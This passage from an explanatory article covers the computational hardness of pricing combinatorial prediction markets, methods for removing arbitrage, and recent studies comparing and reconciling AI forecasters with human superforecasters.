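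If all n worlds start at the same price, the market maker can lose at most b × ln n. With b at €100, it could lose at most about €4,400 on the basketball tournament. This limit grows in proportion to the number of games, even though the number of worlds doubles with each added game.

### Counting worlds by trading

The subsidy is affordable, but the prices may take too long to calculate. Chen and colleagues proved that pricing is #P-hard, which means that a fast way to calculate prices would also give a fast way to count the solutions to any problem in NP. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists.

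We can see why with three yes/no questions and eight worlds that each start with a weight of 1. A trader buys enough tickets on "rain or a late ferry" to multiply the weight of every world where that is true by 8, then does the same for "dry weather or a late meeting". The four worlds where both statements are true now have a weight of 64 each, and the other four have a weight of 8 each. The total is 288, and dividing it by 64 and rounding down gives 4, the number of worlds where both statements are true. The market maker needs this total to calculate what to charge, because the cost function is b times the logarithm of the total.

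The same method works for any number of such statements if each purchase multiplies the weights by 2^N, where N is the number of questions. A market maker that could always calculate its charges quickly could therefore count the worlds that satisfy any list of two-part statements. Counting them is #P-hard, although finding one such world is easy.

Horse races show that the computational difficulty comes from having to quote a price for every bet. For bets such as "horse A will finish third", matching willing traders takes only polynomial time, but pricing the same bets under Hanson's rule is #P-hard. Chen and colleagues approximate these prices. Ten horses can finish in 3.6 million orders, but their method stores only 100 prices, one for each horse in each position. After every trade, it rescales the rows and columns of this table until each adds up to about 1. The resulting prices differ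 from those of the exact rule, but the market maker's loss is still limited.

### Three ways to run the market anyway

Restricting the bets can make prices easier to compute. Chen, Sharad Goel and David Pennock showed in 2008 that if people can bet only on how far each team will advance in a knockout tournament, a Bayesian network gives exact prices in polynomial time. But this method doesn't cover a bet such as "Duke will win more games than Cornell".

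Another way is to relax the demand for coherence. The program runs a small market for each quantity, such as the number of games Duke will win, and links these markets with simple constraints. In 2010 Duke and Cornell could have met only in the fifth round, so at most one of them could win five or more games. If the markets price these two events at 0.6 and 0.5, the prices add up to more than 1, and a trader could make a guaranteed profit. The program makes the profitable trades itself until the prices satisfy the constraint. It can do this quickly, but prices that satisfy every constraint on its list may still be incoherent, like the credences of 0.5 for each of three piers. In 2013 Miroslav Dudík and colleagues described a market on US elections in which they had used constraints of this kind.

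Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016), in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, add a third method, which periodically moves the relaxed prices to the nearest coherent ones. It avoids listing all the worlds by repeating these steps:

1. Start with a short list of worlds and find the mixture of them whose prices are closest to the market's.
2. Use an integer programming solver, which optimises over yes/no choices under linear constraints, to find the world that looks most useful to add.
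3. Add that world to the list, and stop when the possible remaining improvement is small enough.

The first step uses a logarithmic distance, and its minimum equals the profit a trader could guarantee by exploiting the incoherence. A short list can be enough, just as a short list of worlds can prove that credences are coherent. The solver can take exponential time in the worst case, so the program can interrupt it and continue with the relaxed prices.

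### Replaying the 2010 tournament

Yahoo's market priced its tickets by sampling outcomes. To prevent easy arbitrage, it drew one sample for the price it quoted and another for the price it charged, so some people paid significantly more or less than they expected.

Kroer and colleagues replayed 63,689 of the 93,036 bets under three systems: separate markets, relaxed prices, and relaxed prices with full projection onto coherent ones. They knew what each person had paid but not the most that person would have paid, so they drew that limit at random. They measured accuracy by the logarithm of each system's price for the actual result. The table shows the median improvement from adding projection to relaxed prices, for all the quantities in the market and for the bets people bought.

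| Period | All quantities | Bets people bought |
|---|---|---|
| Whole replay | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| Without the first 16 games | 12.4% | 5.6% |
| After the first completed projection | 38% | 9% |

Removing arbitrage improved accuracy. A full projection always brings some gain at the moment it is made, for the same reason that moving incoherent credences to the nearest coherent ones improves the Brier score in every world. The replay shows how large the gain was and that it lasted as trading continued. But the gains are measured as percentages of a penalty that shrinks towards zero as games finish, so late improvements look large. The replay also covers only one tournament, and its traders couldn't react to the new prices.

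With a 30-minute limit, the first projection succeeded only after 45 of the 63 games. By then at most 2^18 outcomes (about 262,000) remained, few enough for a computer to list, so the replay doesn't show that the method can remove all arbitrage from a space of 2^63 outcomes. The solver could, however, quickly identify tickets whose value already followed from finished games, even at full size. Fixing those tickets' prices gave a small improvement before the first projection.

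### Reconciling an AI's separate forecasts

AI forecasters usually answer each question separately, with no market maker to connect the answers. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried to make such forecasts consistent without losing accuracy. They used ForecastBench, a benchmark with two kinds of yes/no questions. Market questions come from prediction platforms, and dataset questions from regularly updated data such as economic statistics and share prices.

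For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a cluster of related ones. These included the original question's negation, a chain of events in which each implies the next and, where possible, a set of alternatives, exactly one of which must happen. The clusters had about seven questions on average. GPT-5.1 then searched the web and forecast each question separately, with a short explanation. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, read all the forecasts and explanations in the cluster and gave a new probability for each question.

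Yuan and colleagues trained the smaller model on earlier questions. They penalized it roughly equally for its Brier score on questions with known outcomes, its inconsistency within each cluster, and its distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts. They tested it on 243 market questions and 1,344 dataset questions published after the model's release, giving the two groups equal weight.

The correction lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138, an improvement of 9.3%, and reduced the measures of inconsistency by 82% to 90%. Forecasts for a question and its negation should sum to 1, and the typical (root-mean-square) gap between their sum and 1 fell from about 0.22 to 0.07. GPT-5.1 had also been less accurate on the negations, with a Brier score of 0.176, although coherent forecasts would have scored the same on both versions. The smaller model lowered the score on the negations to 0.141.

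The next table compares the method with alternatives and with versions that lack one component. All figures are changes from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Error in sums that should be 1 | Error in the order of nested events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection onto consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
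| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Full method without explanations | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Full method without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |

Projection removes every inconsistency but doesn't identify which forecast is wrong. Suppose a system gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. Projection moves both to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, the second forecast improves more than the first gets worse, so the total squared error falls. But someone who asked only the first question gets a worse answer. The explanations might show that the second forecast relied on an outdated poll, which would be a reason to change only that one.

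The explanations account for most of the gain in accuracy, while consistency seems to contribute little. The method was about as accurate without the consistency penalty, and also when it used ten forecasts of the same question instead of forecasts of related ones. Neither version's Brier score differed significantly from the full method's. The full method was clearly more consistent than a plain average of ten runs, but its advantage in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.21). The results show that a system can become more consistent without losing accuracy, but not that consistency made it more accurate.

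Yuan and colleagues say that cost and running time prevent them from applying the method to large numbers of related forecasts. The method reconciles answers only within a cluster, so forecasts in different clusters can still contradict each other. It also needs someone to supply the logical relations, and it handles only the three types that the clusters contain, so it couldn't use, for example, the knowledge that a rise in interest rates makes a fall in house prices more likely.

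### AI systems against expert forecasters

AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on standard questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

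The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving systems with human predictions that are no longer updated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute itself says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned to collect new predictions from superforecasters in autumn 2026.

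The forecasting platform Metaculus compares people and bots on the same questions each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to be statistically significant. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot.

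In September 2026, an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says results from such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

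Market prices are harder to beat. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price with each market question, so any forecaster can copy it. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, found that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had scored worse than that price by August. None had beaten it by a statistically significant margin after a correction for testing so many forecasters at once. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The correction is strict, so some forecasters may still be slightly better than the price. If AI and people tie on these questions, that may be partly because both saw the price.

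Some AI developers have made money by betting against market prices. The Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch gained 6% in about three months on a $100,000 portfolio, and that a developer at another company turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The second result was among the best in the betting platform's history, so it is a poor guide to what a typical AI trader would earn.

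### What averaging can and can't remove

Averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 lowered its Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142 in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues. Averaging removes only errors that vary from run to run, and ten runs should remove about nine tenths of their contribution to the score. Averaging an unlimited number of runs would therefore lower the score only to about 0.141. The remaining 0.141 comes from errors that all the runs share and from events nobody could have predicted.

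Different models can share errors too. In tests on football matches in 2026, leading models agreed with each other far more often than they were right, and taking a majority vote did not improve accuracy. A vote can't correct an error that most of the models make, such as predicting too few draws.

Developers combine different models to try to make their errors more varied. According to the Hindustan Times, the best forecasting systems have models from several companies investigate different parts of a question and debate the answer. Cassi's system also combines several models and has another one analyse their reasoning. These systems do well in competitions, but their results don't show how much of the success comes from variety and how much from better research.

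Adding more forecasters can make an average worse. In the summer 2026 results, the team of ten top bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The weaker bots apparently added more error than they cancelled.

Another common technique is to push forecasts towards 0 or 1. This makes sense when forecasters have independent evidence, which a plain average undercounts. It can also correct forecasts that tend to stay too close to 0.5. Yuan and colleagues tried multiplying the log-odds of GPT-5.1's forecasts by √3, which turns 0.70 into 0.81. The Brier score got 1.7% worse, and the squared inconsistency between questions and their negations grew by 61%. For instance, if a claim has 0.70 and its negation 0.50, the adjustment raises their sum from 1.20 to 1.31. The test used only one model's forecasts, so it doesn't show whether the technique helps with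 an average of forecasts from people who know different things.

### Questions without a score

Questions affect these rankings only after they resolve. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the benchmark's resolved set leans towards short-term questions and those generated from datasets. Success at predicting next month's share prices is weak evidence of skill at making forecasts for 2040. People also have to write the questions, so the records leave out possibilities that nobody thought to ask about.

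Underestimating the probability of a rare event barely affects the expected Brier score. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening and a forecaster puts it at 0.1%. This tenfold mistake worsens the expected score by only 0.00008, less than a hundredth of the improvement that Yuan and colleagues achieved. The mistake would also be hard to notice, because even with 100 independent disasters that each have a 1% chance, there is about a 37% chance that none will happen.

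Separate yes/no questions also reveal little about how events depend on each other. Suppose two forecasters both give rain a probability of 0.5 and a late ferry a probability of 0.5, but one thinks the two are unrelated and the other thinks they always occur together. The first gives "rain and a late ferry" a probability of 0.25 and the second gives it 0.5, yet their scores on the two separate questions will be identical whatever happens. In a large possibility space, most of a reasoner's beliefs are about such connections.

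Conditional questions test them more directly, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a certain party wins the next election. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts interviewed for the article thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, and a new benchmark was a few months away. A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true, so forecasts about a policy's effects can't be scored if nobody adopts the policy.
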